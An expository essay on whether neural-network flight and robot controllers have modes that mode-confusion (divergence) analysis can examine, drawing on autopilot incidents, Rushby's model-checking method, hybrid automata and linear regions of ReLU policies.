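# Whether learned controllers have modes that divergence analysis can target

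## How mode-confusion analysis compares a machine with its operator's expectations

Mode-confusion analysis is a technique for finding situations in which an automated machine is in one mode while its operator believes it is in another. It grew out of research on airliner cockpits in the 1990s. Psychologists had collected cases of trained crews losing track of their autopilots, and computer scientists then developed tools to search designs for such cases. The technique suits autopilots because their designers name each mode and write down what leads from one to the next. Neural networks now do some of the same work in drones, cars and walking robots, but nobody writes down modes for them. The technique is useful for these controllers only if they have modes of a kind it can analyze.

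A mode is a condition of a machine that determines which kind of behaviour it shows. An airliner's flight guidance system, which computes pitch and roll commands, has vertical modes such as Vertical Speed, Altitude Hold and Go Around. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) uses software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson's definition of a mode as a "mutually exclusive set of system behaviors".

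A mental model is the operator's working theory of how the machine behaves. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, defines an automation surprise as the machine doing something that the operator's mental model did not predict. Mode confusion is an automation surprise that happens because the machine is in a different mode from the one the operator assumes, so the operator applies expectations that would have been right in the assumed mode. Joshi and colleagues use the terms more loosely, as near synonyms. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, complained that a decade of research had left it unclear what a mode confusion is. They define it by what the user can observe of the machine.

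On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The A320's autopilot could descend at a chosen vertical speed or along a chosen angle. Pilots set both values with the same knob and read them in the same window. According to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, the crew meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, which the window would have shown as "-3.3". Bredereke and Lankenau put the intended descent at about 1,000 feet per minute. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute, shown as "-33" in vertical-speed mode, and hit the ground about 45 seconds after the descent began. The investigators thought it highly probable that the two modes had been mixed up but could not establish it. They also faulted the two pilots' poor communication. Later displays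 add two zeros to the vertical speed.

Less serious cases are common. Joshi and colleagues cite an MIT study that found 184 incidents involving mode awareness in NASA's aviation safety reports. They also cite an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, published in 1999, in which 73% of respondents had at some time accidentally selected a wrong mode and 61% agreed that the automation still surprised them. Both sets of figures come from pilots' own reports, and neither gives a rate per flight.

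### The MD-88 incident

Rushby's worked example comes from a NASA study in which twenty-two airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA described one of the resulting altitude errors, which became known as the "kill-the-capture" case.

The MD-88 autopilot has a pitch mode, which governs how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs at a rate set on a dial. In indicated air speed mode, it climbs at whatever rate keeps the air speed constant, and in altitude hold mode it stays level. A fourth pitch mode, altitude capture, briefly takes over to level the aircraft off at the end of a climb. The pilot can also arm a separate capture function. With capture armed, the climb ends at the altitude in the selector window. With capture disarmed, a climb in vertical speed or air speed mode continues indefinitely. When the aircraft nears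 the selected altitude with capture armed, the autopilot automatically enters the altitude capture pitch mode, which disarms the capture function.

The crew in the simulator had levelled at 2,100 feet after a missed approach and been cleared to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the window, which armed the capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain pressed the air speed button. Three seconds later the autopilot switched to altitude capture and disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode. Because the capture function was now disarmed, the autopilot would not level off at 5,000 feet. The timeline *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event* shows that the pilot had already checked the altimeter and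 the mode display, and was reaching for the wheel, when the mode changed.

As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The captain pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with the altitude warning sounding. The captain's explanation was also wrong, because the capture had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it. The only sign of the vulnerable state was that one small window on the mode display had changed from "ALT" to blank.

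### Running two state machines side by side

Rushby proposes describing both the autopilot and the pilot's expectations as finite state machines and running the two together. A finite state machine has a finite set of states and rules that determine the next state from the current state and an event. A divergence analysis systematically searches for sequences of events after which the two descriptions disagree.

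A model checker searches by starting from the initial state, applying every rule that can fire there, and repeating this from each resulting state. It stops when it has visited every reachable state or found one that breaks a stated condition. Rushby used Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a state-exploration program from Stanford University.

Two variables describe the machine. The first, `pitch_mode`, takes one of four values: `vert_speed`, `ias` (indicated air speed), `alt_cap` or `alt_hold`. The second, `capture_armed`, is true or false. Six rules change them. Three stand for the pilot selecting vertical speed, air speed or altitude hold, and each sets `pitch_mode` accordingly. A fourth stands for the pilot pressing the capture button, which flips `capture_armed`. The remaining two stand for the progress of the flight:

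- *near*: if `capture_armed` is true, `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_cap` and `capture_armed` becomes false;
- *arrived*: if `pitch_mode` is `alt_cap`, or if capture is still armed, `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_hold` and capture is off.

This description contains no speeds or altitudes, and it permits impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude without first approaching it. Rushby accepts this looseness because if a model with too many behaviours contains no fault of the kind he checks for, the real system, with fewer behaviours, contains none either. If the search finds a fault that physics would rule out, the analyst adds detail to the model and repeats the search.

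The mental model needs only one more variable, `ideal_capture`, which records whether the pilot believes the climb has a limit. The model rests on the plausible beliefs that the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs while the capture function controls whether it stops, and that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. So the capture button flips `ideal_capture`, *arrived* sets it to false, and *near* leaves it unchanged. The mental model does not include the altitude capture pitch mode. Rushby does not count this omission as a fault in itself, since a good mental model leaves out what the operator doesn't need to know.

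Next comes a statement of when the two agree. The real aircraft will level off at the selected altitude if capture is armed or if the autopilot is already flying the capture manoeuvre. The pilot's belief is therefore correct exactly when

`ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = alt_cap)`

Murφ checks this condition in every state it reaches. On a desktop computer of the late 1990s it took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that breaks it:

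| Event | `pitch_mode` | `capture_armed` | `ideal_capture` | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `vert_speed` | false | false | holds |
| Pilot arms capture | `vert_speed` | true | true | holds |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | `alt_cap` | false | true | holds |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | `vert_speed` | false | true | fails |

This is a simplified version of the simulator crew's sequence. After the third line the autopilot has disarmed the capture function, but the pilot's belief is still true because the altitude capture mode will level the aircraft off anyway. Selecting vertical speed removes that last protection, and the pilot's belief becomes false without any sign that the pilot is likely to notice. Bredereke and Lankenau use their own small pair of automata to point out that the surprise can come several events after the two models diverge. In the simulator, the aircraft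 climbed most of a thousand feet between the divergence and the surprise.

Analysts must use their judgement to decide what to do with such a sequence. In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) treat a discrepancy as a place where designers should consider changing the machine, the training material or the procedures.

Changing the machine turned out to be harder than it looked. Leveson and Palmer had already found the kill-the-capture problem by hand, by looking for mode changes that happen without pilot input, and had suggested a repair: leave capture armed throughout the altitude capture manoeuvre and disarm it only on entering altitude hold. When Rushby made that change, Murφ returned a new failing sequence. A pilot who arms capture and then presses altitude hold has now disarmed the capture without knowing it. Rushby altered the rule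 so that altitude hold suspends the capture and leaves it armed, and a third sequence appeared. A pilot who presses the capture button a second time, to cancel, after the manoeuvre has begun will find that the aircraft levels off regardless. Making the autopilot ignore the button during the manoeuvre finally brought the two descriptions into line. Murφ reported no error after exploring seven states. (Three of the pitch modes can occur with capture armed or disarmed, which gives six; altitude capture now occurs only with it armed.)

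Rushby concedes that seven states is a tiny problem and says he has no idea whether his rules match the real MD-88. The example is evidence about the method, which rediscovered behavior that had surprised a real crew and exposed a side effect of the repair that the manual analysis had not reported.

The same model can also represent a pilot who forgets. Rushby added a rule named "whoops" that flips `ideal_capture` at random moments, and the agreement condition then failed in many places. He then assumed a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and a pilot who looks at it before every action. Agreement matters most just after the pilot acts, so he checked the condition only at those points, and it held.

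### Where the mental model comes from

Bredereke and Lankenau note that mental models shift as people learn and forget, and that extracting one from an individual is difficult and expensive. Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, argues that the analyst rarely needs an individual's model. In his view, most of the surprises in the literature come from designs so irregular that no plausible mental model could follow them, and a generic model is enough to expose such designs. The analyst builds this generic model from the switches and displays the operator can see, the manual, and the ordinary expectation that transitions follow some simple pattern. The psychologist Denis Javaux proposed that operators simplify what they learned in training as they gain experience, forgetting rare transitions and merging similar rules. Rushby suggests applying those simplifications by program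 and checking the simplified model against the design as well.

Rushby's strongest example, in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (2001), is a case from the Boeing 737. An aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet, and its autopilot begins the capture manoeuvre at 25,000. At 26,000, the pilot turns the altitude dial to a new value. The aircraft climbs to the new altitude and levels off if it is 26,500, descends to it if it is 25,500, and climbs without limit if it is 24,500. The outcome differs because the autopilot compares the new value with the altitude at which the manoeuvre began, which no display shows the pilot.

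Rushby tested the natural guess that the aircraft always goes to the altitude on the dial, and Murφ found a sequence in which it doesn't. The rule implied by the training manual failed in the opposite direction. No compromise between the two can work, because a model built from what the pilot can see leaves out the one quantity that determines the outcome. In 1989 a crew climbing past 26,500 feet was cleared down to 24,000, set the dial, and had reached 28,500 before a controller asked about it. To model this example, Rushby had to include altitude, which he reduced to eleven levels.

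The argument is convincing for designs as bad as this one. It is weaker where the machine is regular and the operator is mistaken, since a generic model will match the machine and the search will find nothing. Rushby presents the method as a way to find faults, not to prove there are none. He also says it does not help with operators who recall the wrong model or have too much to attend to.

### Modes with continuous motion

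The MD-88 rules leave out motion, which is most of what a flying or walking machine does. The standard way to add it is to use a hybrid automaton, a model with a finite set of modes, continuous change within each mode, and switches between them. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) gives each mode a flow condition, usually a differential equation, and an invariant, which must stay true while the machine remains in that mode. Each switch has a jump condition, which combines a guard that determines when the switch may happen with a reset that determines the variables' new values.

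Henzinger's first example is a thermostat. Let *x* be the temperature.

- In mode Off, d*x*/d*t* = −0.1*x*. The invariant is *x* ≥ 18, and the guard for switching on is *x* < 19.
- In mode On, d*x*/d*t* = 5 − 0.1*x*. The invariant is *x* ≤ 22, and the guard for switching off is *x* > 21.

The heater may therefore come on at any temperature below 19 degrees and must come on before the temperature drops below 18. At 20 degrees, the temperature falls at 2 degrees per unit of time in mode Off and rises at 3 in mode On, so someone who reads only the thermometer cannot tell whether it will fall or rise.

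The thermostat has no resets, since the temperature does not jump when the heater switches. Henzinger's model of a train on a circular track resets the variable for the train's distance from a crossing gate. When the train is 100 metres past the gate, this variable jumps from −100 to a value between 1,900 and 4,900, because the train is now approaching the same gate from the far side.

In *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing*, Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues modelled an airliner's landing system in this form. Its modes include Flare, the last part of the descent, and three stages of an aborted landing: full thrust, a climb with the landing gear up, and level flight at a set altitude. Each mode has its own permitted range of speeds and angles. For instance, the flight path may slope between 6 degrees down and level in Flare, and between level and 13.3 degrees up in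 the climb. The pilot triggers the switch from Flare to full thrust. A positive rate of climb then triggers the switch to the climb, and reaching the set altitude triggers the switch to level flight.

To compare this model with the cockpit display, Oishi and colleagues first computed the sets of speeds, angles and heights from which the autopilot could keep the aircraft within its limits. They used the boundaries of those sets to divide each mode into a few regions, which turned the continuous model into a finite one. They then compared the finite model with a finite state machine of the display, which is the same kind of comparison as Rushby's.

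### Controllers that come from training

A policy is a function that turns observations into control actions. In a learned controller the function is a neural network, which in its simplest form is a chain of multiplications and additions with a fixed nonlinear step between them. With three hidden layers, an observation vector *o* becomes a command vector *u* as follows:

*h*₁ = σ(*W*₁*o* + *b*₁), *h*₂ = σ(*W*₂*h*₁ + *b*₂), *h*₃ = σ(*W*₃*h*₂ + *b*₃), *u* = *W*₄*h*₃ + *b*₄

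The matrices *W* and vectors *b* hold the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters. The function σ acts on each entry separately. Common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve.

Useful controllers can be this small. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with three layers of 64 units and about ten thousand parameters. It takes in 24 numbers about a racing drone's estimated state and outputs four motor commands 500 times a second. In April 2025, drones flying with such networks beat three human champion pilots in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi.

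Reinforcement learning set those parameters. The network flew a simulated drone, a reward function scored the result, and an algorithm adjusted the parameters to make actions that led to higher scores more likely. The reward included terms for progress along the track and for crashing. The simulator also varied the drone's physical properties at random, mostly by 40% or more, so that the trained network would tolerate differences between the simulated and real drones. The Abu Dhabi track included a split-S, in which the drone flies through an upper gate and dives back through a lower one in the opposite direction. A spectator would call the split-S a distinct manoeuvre, but the reward had no term specifically for it.

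The drone network is a feedforward policy: it has no memory, and its action depends only on the current observation. A recurrent policy carries an internal memory vector *m* from one time step to the next, so that

*m*ₜ = *F*(*m*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) and *u*ₜ = *G*(*m*ₜ)

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) explain why memory helps a single policy that has to fly many different quadrotors (drones with four propellers). A feedforward policy cannot tell from the observation alone which quadrotor it is flying, so in any situation that is dangerous for the weakest one, it must act cautiously even when the one it is flying could do better. A recurrent policy can infer the difference from how the quadrotor has responded so far.

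Eschmann and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 1,000 feedforward teachers, each on one simulated quadrotor, and then trained one recurrent student to imitate them all. The student, which has 2,084 parameters, flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms and adapted to unfamiliar ones within milliseconds. Like the thermostat at 20 degrees, it can respond to the same observation in different ways depending on what happened before. It stores that history in a vector of unnamed, continuously varying numbers, whereas the thermostat uses a variable that is either On or Off.

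### What the method takes as given

Before running Murφ, Rushby had a finite list of modes and six short rules describing the transitions between them. The modes were the four pitch modes and the capture function, which he could take from accounts of how the autopilot works. Joshi and colleagues had the same kind of information for a larger system. The mode logic of their flight guidance system consisted almost entirely of true-or-false variables and variables with a short list of named values, which they call ideally suited to model checking. People who knew the specification could list only nineteen ways of entering the default roll mode, but the analysis found twenty-one. It could find the other two because the transitions were already written down. Training the drone network and the quadrotor policy produced only parameters, without a list of modes or a description of transitions.

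## The argument that learned controllers have no modes to analyse

The lack of a list of modes is the basis of an argument that divergence analysis cannot apply to learned controllers at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. Divergence analysis can compare the machine with the operator's expectations exhaustively only if the machine has a finite set of modes.
2. The analyst must be able to read the transitions between modes.
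3. Each mode must be something the operator could in principle know about. Otherwise the operator has no belief about it that could be wrong.
4. A trained network offers continuous numbers, no written transitions and no names.
5. Divergence analysis therefore has nothing on the machine's side to compare with the operator's expectations.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction from the method's assumptions, though published work supports its separate premises. On the nature of trained networks, Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that people find it harder to form an accurate mental model of a machine-learning system than of traditional automation, because in the former "distinct logic or rules are not apparent". Even the developers often don't know which features of a situation the system relies on, so users base their expectations on experience and often get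 them wrong. Endsley adds that a system which keeps learning can change after its users have formed a model of it, but this does not apply to a policy whose parameters stay fixed after training. The paper covers AI systems in general and does not discuss modes. It is also mainly about the operator's difficulty, while the argument above is about the analyst's.

On the need for finitely many modes, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2013) observe in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that many of the systems in this literature were already discrete, or that analysts had simplified them to make them so. They put the limit for methods that handle continuous quantities at about half a dozen variables. That figure is old, but the racing drone's network takes 24 variables as input, about four times the limit.

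In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) assume that engineers can model the machine because they design it, and that modelling the human is considerably harder. This is true of a controller designed with modes, because engineers can read its transitions. In *LEMCA* (2026), for example, every mode has a number and every transition is a Python function that returns true or false. Engineers design a learned controller's training process rather than its transitions, so the machine becomes hard to model too.

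The argument still has a gap between its fourth premise, which is about the written record that training leaves, and its conclusion, which is about what an analyst can use. Three claims could fill it: the controller has no modes, it has modes that nobody can identify, or it has far too many to use. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

### No modes, unreadable modes, or too many

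The most radical claim is that a learned controller has no modes in any useful sense, because its behaviour does not come in distinct kinds. Suppose a network smoothly increases a car's braking as the gap ahead closes. An observer could call light braking one mode and hard braking another, but the boundary would be arbitrary, since nothing else about the car changes when the braking crosses it.

It doesn't follow that every controller made of continuous numbers is like this. Take a memory that consists of a single number *m*, with the update rule

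*m*ₜ = tanh(2*m*ₜ₋₁ + *o*ₜ)

When the input *o* is zero, *m* settles at about 0.96 if it starts above zero and at about −0.96 if it starts below. From −0.96, a single input of 1 moves it to about −0.72, and it then returns to −0.96. A single input of 2 moves it just past zero, and it then climbs to 0.96 and stays there. Every quantity here is continuous and nobody has labelled any modes, yet the unit holds one of two values as long as its inputs stay small, much as the thermostat stays On or Off. Whether networks trained to fly or walk contain anything similar is an empirical question.

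A more moderate claim is that the modes may exist but nobody can identify them from the network. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes deep networks as black boxes whose behaviour is hard to predict in all scenarios, and contrasts them with deterministic software. The contrast is misleading for a small controller with fixed parameters. The quadrotor policy consists of 2,084 numbers and a fixed calculation. Anyone who has them can run the same sequence of observations and get the same commands every time, although engineers lack a short description of what the calculation does.

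Divergence analysis works well when a condition is hidden only from the operator, since its purpose is to expose such conditions, but it cannot start if the analyst doesn't know about the condition either. In the Boeing 737 example, the pilot could not see the quantity that determined the outcome, but Rushby knew of it and could put it in the model.

The third claim is that a learned controller has too many internal states to search in practice. The number of states is finite because a digital computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, but a memory of just sixteen 32-bit numbers has 2⁵¹² possible settings, or about 10¹⁵⁴. By comparison, Rushby described searches through tens of millions of states as routine and said that symbolic methods, which handle whole sets of states at once, often go far beyond that. A network with ReLU units also divides its inputs into a finite but often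 enormous number of linear regions and computes one fixed affine function in each.

A million modes would be hard to compute with, and an operator could not learn them either. Rushby proposed measuring a machine's complexity by the number of states in the simplest mental model that can keep track of it. If that model needs many states, the machine may be too complex for people to operate reliably. By that standard, the analysis succeeds if it finds a million modes that all matter to the operator, because it has shown that the controller is unsuitable for human supervision. The number of modes is a real obstacle when most of them make no difference to the operator but the analyst cannot tell which ones to merge.

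### Policies without memory

Feedforward policies pose a further difficulty because they have no memory in which to store a mode. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a feedforward ReLU network steers a system in discrete time steps and the system's possible next states depend only on its previous state. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) likewise defines a closed-loop neural controller as one that computes each command from the current state. Any persistence in the controller's behaviour therefore has to come from the environment or the vehicle.

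For example, a feedforward policy that receives only the temperature cannot reproduce a thermostat that switches the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21, since at 20 degrees the heater should sometimes be on and sometimes off. If the policy also receives the heater's present setting, it can repeat that setting between the two thresholds. The combined system then behaves like a thermostat with two modes, but the heater, not the network, stores the mode.

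A drone's momentum can also carry history from one controller step to the next. A drone that has rolled upside down stays that way for many of its controller's two-millisecond steps, and meanwhile the network receives observations typical of inverted flight. The software around the network can store history too, for example by feeding the previous command back in as an observation or estimating the drone's position from a series of past measurements.

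An analyst who looks only inside a feedforward network can therefore find, at most, categories of observation. A lasting mode would belong to the closed loop, which is the controller and the thing it controls evolving together as one system. Where the mode is located need not matter to the operator. Bass, Feigh and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems*, argue that a true automation surprise is a mismatch between the pilots' mental model and the aircraft behaviour they observe on their instruments or feel in their seats.

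### Rushby's answer to infinite state spaces

Rushby recognised in 2002 that real systems often have infinitely many states, or too many to search. He proposed abstraction, which merges detailed states or events whose differences do not matter for the purpose at hand. An analyst looking for mode confusion models only the mode transitions and leaves out what the machine does within each mode. In the MD-88 model, for instance, it matters only whether the aircraft is near the selected altitude or has reached it.

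The model can omit a lot of detail because the aim is to find faults, not to prove their absence. Rushby cites experience from hardware and protocol design, where a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more problems than a partial search of the real system.

Bass and colleagues, including Rushby, extended this approach to continuous motion. Their example is the speed protection on older Airbus aircraft. If an aircraft descended too fast for its configuration, the autopilot could abandon the descent and climb towards the altitude in the selector window. In September 1994 a change of this kind surprised the crew of a Tarom A310 approaching Paris Orly. After the crew tried to respond, the aircraft pitched up violently and stalled.

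Bass and colleagues replaced the equations of flight with crude relations, such as altitude increasing when the pitch angle is positive. They then searched for sequences in which the aircraft climbs strongly while the pilots intend to descend. The first result was physically absurd, because the airspeed jumped from 200 to 401 in a single step. After they limited airspeed changes to 10 per step, the search produced a plausible sequence. The pilots start a descent with a higher altitude still in the window and extend the flaps. This lowers the maximum safe speed to below the current speed, and the autopilot begins a climb.

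The model contains almost nothing about how the autopilot flies in each mode. For the climb mode, it specifies little more than that the pitch angle may not be negative. But it gives the exact condition for switching modes, because Airbus had designed that condition and the analysts could look it up. With a learned controller, the analyst has every parameter of the law that produces the commands but lacks the condition for switching modes.

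Bass and colleagues state that their approach assumes the developer designed the system, explicitly or implicitly, so that people can operate it with a fairly simple model, and that training manuals are partly meant to convey that model. The developers of a learned controller do choose its reward and the commands it accepts, so some design of this kind may remain, but nobody designed the transitions.

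A learned controller has no design to consult, so the analyst doesn't know which details are safe to drop. Rushby could reduce altitude to two events, *near* and *arrived*, because accounts of the autopilot explain that the capture manoeuvre begins near the selected altitude and ends when the aircraft reaches it. For the 737 he had to put altitude back in, because the outcome depended on it. Most of the work in analysing a learned controller is discovering which quantities matter, which the analyst has to do before merging the rest.

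A loose abstraction like Rushby's can only produce false alarms, but one that omits some of the machine's real behaviour can miss surprises. A description built from recorded runs is likely to omit some. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) extracts a state machine from a purpose-built trained controller by grouping internal states that lie close together. The extracted machine reproduces the recorded runs but leaves undefined any transition that did not occur in them. Rare transitions are the most likely to be missing, and if Javaux is right about how operators simplify what they learned, these are also the transitions that operators forget.

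The fault-finding part of Rushby's reply applies better to learned controllers. Bass and colleagues intended to test each suspicious scenario in a detailed simulator, and developers who train a policy in simulation already have one. If the network behaves in the simulator as the rough model predicted, the analyst has found a surprise worth investigating, however poor the model was. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there are no surprises, since the model may lack the relevant transition.

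Rushby's later work is more pessimistic, but it aims at assurance, which requires much more understanding of a controller than finding some of its faults does. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that this is infeasible for AI and machine learning. They recommend surrounding the learned component with simpler systems that guard it, some of them conventionally engineered and highly assured.

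### Five tests for a candidate mode

Divergence analysis can use a mode in a learned controller only if it serves the same function as `pitch_mode` and `capture_armed` did in Rushby's model. Five tests follow from this requirement, based on how the method works rather than on an established standard.

The first test is separation, which requires the candidate modes to correspond to distinct kinds of behaviour rather than parts of a gradual range. A variable in a finite state machine has one value or another, so it either matches the operator's belief or doesn't. If most of the machine's behaviour falls between two supposed modes, as it does for the smoothly braking car, the modes fail this test because the result of the comparison depends on where the analyst drew the line.

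To count as persistent, a mode must last longer than one control step, because an operator can't hold a belief about a condition that changes 500 times a second. The minimum duration may still be far shorter than a human reaction time. In the MD-88 simulator, an altitude capture mode that lasted a tenth of a second was enough to cause the altitude error. The racing drone's controller runs 50 steps in that time.

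A candidate passes the test of effect if knowing the mode improves predictions of what the machine will do and changing the mode changes the machine's actions. Prediction alone is not enough, because a light that is on whenever capture is armed predicts whether the aircraft will level off, but unscrewing the bulb does not alter the flight. To test the second condition, an experimenter can change a recurrent policy's memory vector directly while keeping the observation the same, but with a feedforward policy the experimenter has to change something in the vehicle or its surroundings.

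Modes are stable if another reasonable method finds the same ones. Two analysts who read the same autopilot specification will list the same pitch modes, because the designers named them. Nobody named the modes of a trained network, so the list may be a product of the analyst's tool. A clustering program set to find four groups will return four whether or not the data contain any. *Differentiable Exact Learning* offers a partial check, since its extracted state machine stops changing once the sample of runs is large enough. This shows only that one method gives consistent results as data are added. It would be stronger evidence if methods that work in different ways found the same modes.

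The last test is relevance, which requires that the mode affect what the operator should do. Rushby applied a version of this test when he checked for agreement only after the pilot's actions. Bolton and colleagues describe a related idea from Heymann and Degani, who group a machine's states into "specification classes", the sets of states that the analyst thinks the operator must tell apart. Their procedure then merges states within a class wherever this creates no inconsistency that could lead to mode confusion. A learned controller might have thousands of conditions that pass the other four tests. If these require only three different operator responses, the analyst can try to reduce them to a model small enough to search and simple enough for a person to learn.

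## Linear regions of a neural network as the modes of a hybrid automaton

A neural network built from ReLU units consists of discrete pieces, which are the most literal candidates for modes. Each unit is on when its weighted inputs plus a constant add up to a positive number. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The resulting string of digits is the network's activation pattern.

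As long as the pattern stays the same, the network computes a single affine function. Units that are off contribute nothing and units that are on pass their sums along unchanged, so the layers multiply out to

*f*(*x*) = *W*ᵣ*x* + *b*ᵣ

where *x* is the observation and *r* identifies the pattern. For a network with three hidden layers, *W*ᵣ = *W*₄*D*₃*W*₃*D*₂*W*₂*D*₁*W*₁. Each *D* is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on in that layer and a 0 for every unit that is off. The vector *b*ᵣ adds up the layers' constants after the later matrices have acted on them. A linear region is the set of all observations that produce one pattern.

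*In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka, 2020) describes the geometry of the linear regions. Each first-layer unit switches on at a flat boundary that runs across the whole input space. The boundary of a second-layer unit bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary. Together the boundaries cut the input space into convex polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides and no dents. A network with *N* units has at most 2ᴺ regions, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷ for 192 units, but this limit is very loose because no input can produce most of the combinations of on and off units.

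Anyone with the network's parameters can compute the activation pattern, the control law and the nearest region boundaries for any observation. So if linear regions count as modes, a learned controller's modes are readable.

### A controller with three regions

Consider a vehicle that has to stay in a lane. Let *x* be its distance in metres to the right of the centre line, and let *u* be the sideways speed that the controller commands, in metres per second to the right. A network with two hidden units computes

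*u* = −2·ReLU(*x* − 1) + 2·ReLU(−*x* − 1)

| Position | Pattern | Command | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* < −1 | 01 | *u* = −2*x* − 2 | correct from the left |
| −1 ≤ *x* ≤ 1 | 00 | *u* = 0 | do nothing |
| *x* > 1 | 10 | *u* = −2*x* + 2 | correct from the right |

The pattern 11 never occurs, because *x* can't be above 1 and below −1 at once.

To turn this network into a hybrid automaton like Henzinger's thermostat, the analyst makes each region a mode and each boundary a switching condition. The affine law becomes a law of motion once the analyst joins it to an equation for the vehicle. Suppose the vehicle moves sideways at the commanded speed while wind pushes it left at 0.5 metres per second, so that d*x*/d*t* = *u* − 0.5. The three modes then have these flows:

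- correct from the left: d*x*/d*t* = −2*x* − 2.5
- do nothing: d*x*/d*t* = −0.5
- correct from the right: d*x*/d*t* = −2*x* + 1.5

A vehicle that starts 3 metres to the right crosses *x* = 1 after about 1.1 seconds. It then drifts left for four seconds and comes to rest at *x* = −1.25, where the correction balances the wind. The regions serve as modes in this small case, because an operator who thinks the vehicle always steers for the centre is wrong throughout the middle region, and a search like Rushby's could find that error.

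They still differ from an autopilot's modes in two ways. First, the position alone determines the region, whereas the thermostat can be on or off at 20 degrees. An operator who sees all the network's inputs and knows the boundaries therefore always knows the mode. Second, neighbouring laws give the same command at their shared boundary, so crossing it never makes the command jump and changes only the gain, which is how much the command changes per metre.

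Adding a third unit, with the term 0.01·ReLU(*x* − 2), changes the gain to the right of 2 metres from −2 to −1.99. At *x* = 3 the controller then commands 3.99 metres per second to the left instead of 4. This fourth region has its own pattern and law, but no operator of this vehicle would care about it.

### Counting regions in trained policies

We need measurements to tell whether real policies look more like the three-region controller or have a great many regions like the fourth. Cohan and colleagues did what they believe is the first detailed study. They trained policies for four simulated bodies that run, walk or swim (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer), using 18 network shapes with 32 to 192 units in one to four layers. They trained each shape five times from different random seeds. One of the largest networks had three layers of 64 units, as the racing drone's does.

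To count regions, they recorded the sequence of states in a run and joined successive states with straight lines. They then worked through the network layer by layer, finding every point on each line at which a unit switched on or off. This gave the number of transitions between regions and the number of different regions the run passed through. The count includes regions so thin that the body skips over them between control steps. They divided the number of transitions by the length of the path and the number of units to get a normalised density.

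The number of regions along a given length of path was roughly proportional to the number of units, with a small further increase in deeper networks. Along a fixed path taken from the finished policy, the number of transitions between regions rose by only about 50% during training. Cohan and colleagues also found densities in the same range when the body moved at random. This suggests that training does not place boundaries where the body needs to change its behaviour, since they would then be denser along the paths the policy uses.

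They also repeated the measurements with a second learning algorithm and with a lunar landing task, which has no repeating gait, and again found no great concentration of regions along the policy's path. The researchers trained new networks of the same shapes to imitate finished HalfCheetah policies, tuning the training until the copies earned similar rewards. The copies had much lower region densities than the originals. Their paths were shorter, so they didn't move in quite the same way, and their initial random parameters were chosen differently. Even so, two networks can do a job about equally well while dividing their inputs very differently.

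*Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) offers a more hopeful argument for regions. Around a stable walking motion, the corrections that keep a robot upright are approximately linear, meaning that a small deviation in its state calls for a proportional change in the command. The paper describes linear regions as natural templates for these corrections, since fitting the network within one region amounts to ordinary linear regression. Different regions could then hold the corrections for different parts of a stride. Cohan and colleagues found that HalfCheetah kept returning to the same regions, which they attribute to its cyclic gait. But an operator supervising a walking robot does not make a new decision for each part of a stride, so such regions would help an engineer more than an operator.

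### The same pieces in designed controllers

Control engineers built controllers out of affine pieces long before they used neural networks. In gain scheduling, which Cohan and colleagues mention as a parallel, an engineer designs separate linear laws for different conditions, such as low and high speed, and the controller switches between them as conditions change. In model predictive control, the controller computes at each step the best sequence of commands for the next few moments, subject to limits such as maximum thrust, and carries out the first command. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka explain that when the model and the limits are linear and the cost is linear or quadratic, the solution is also a piecewise affine function of the current state. Engineers can compute all the pieces in advance, although in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of limits.

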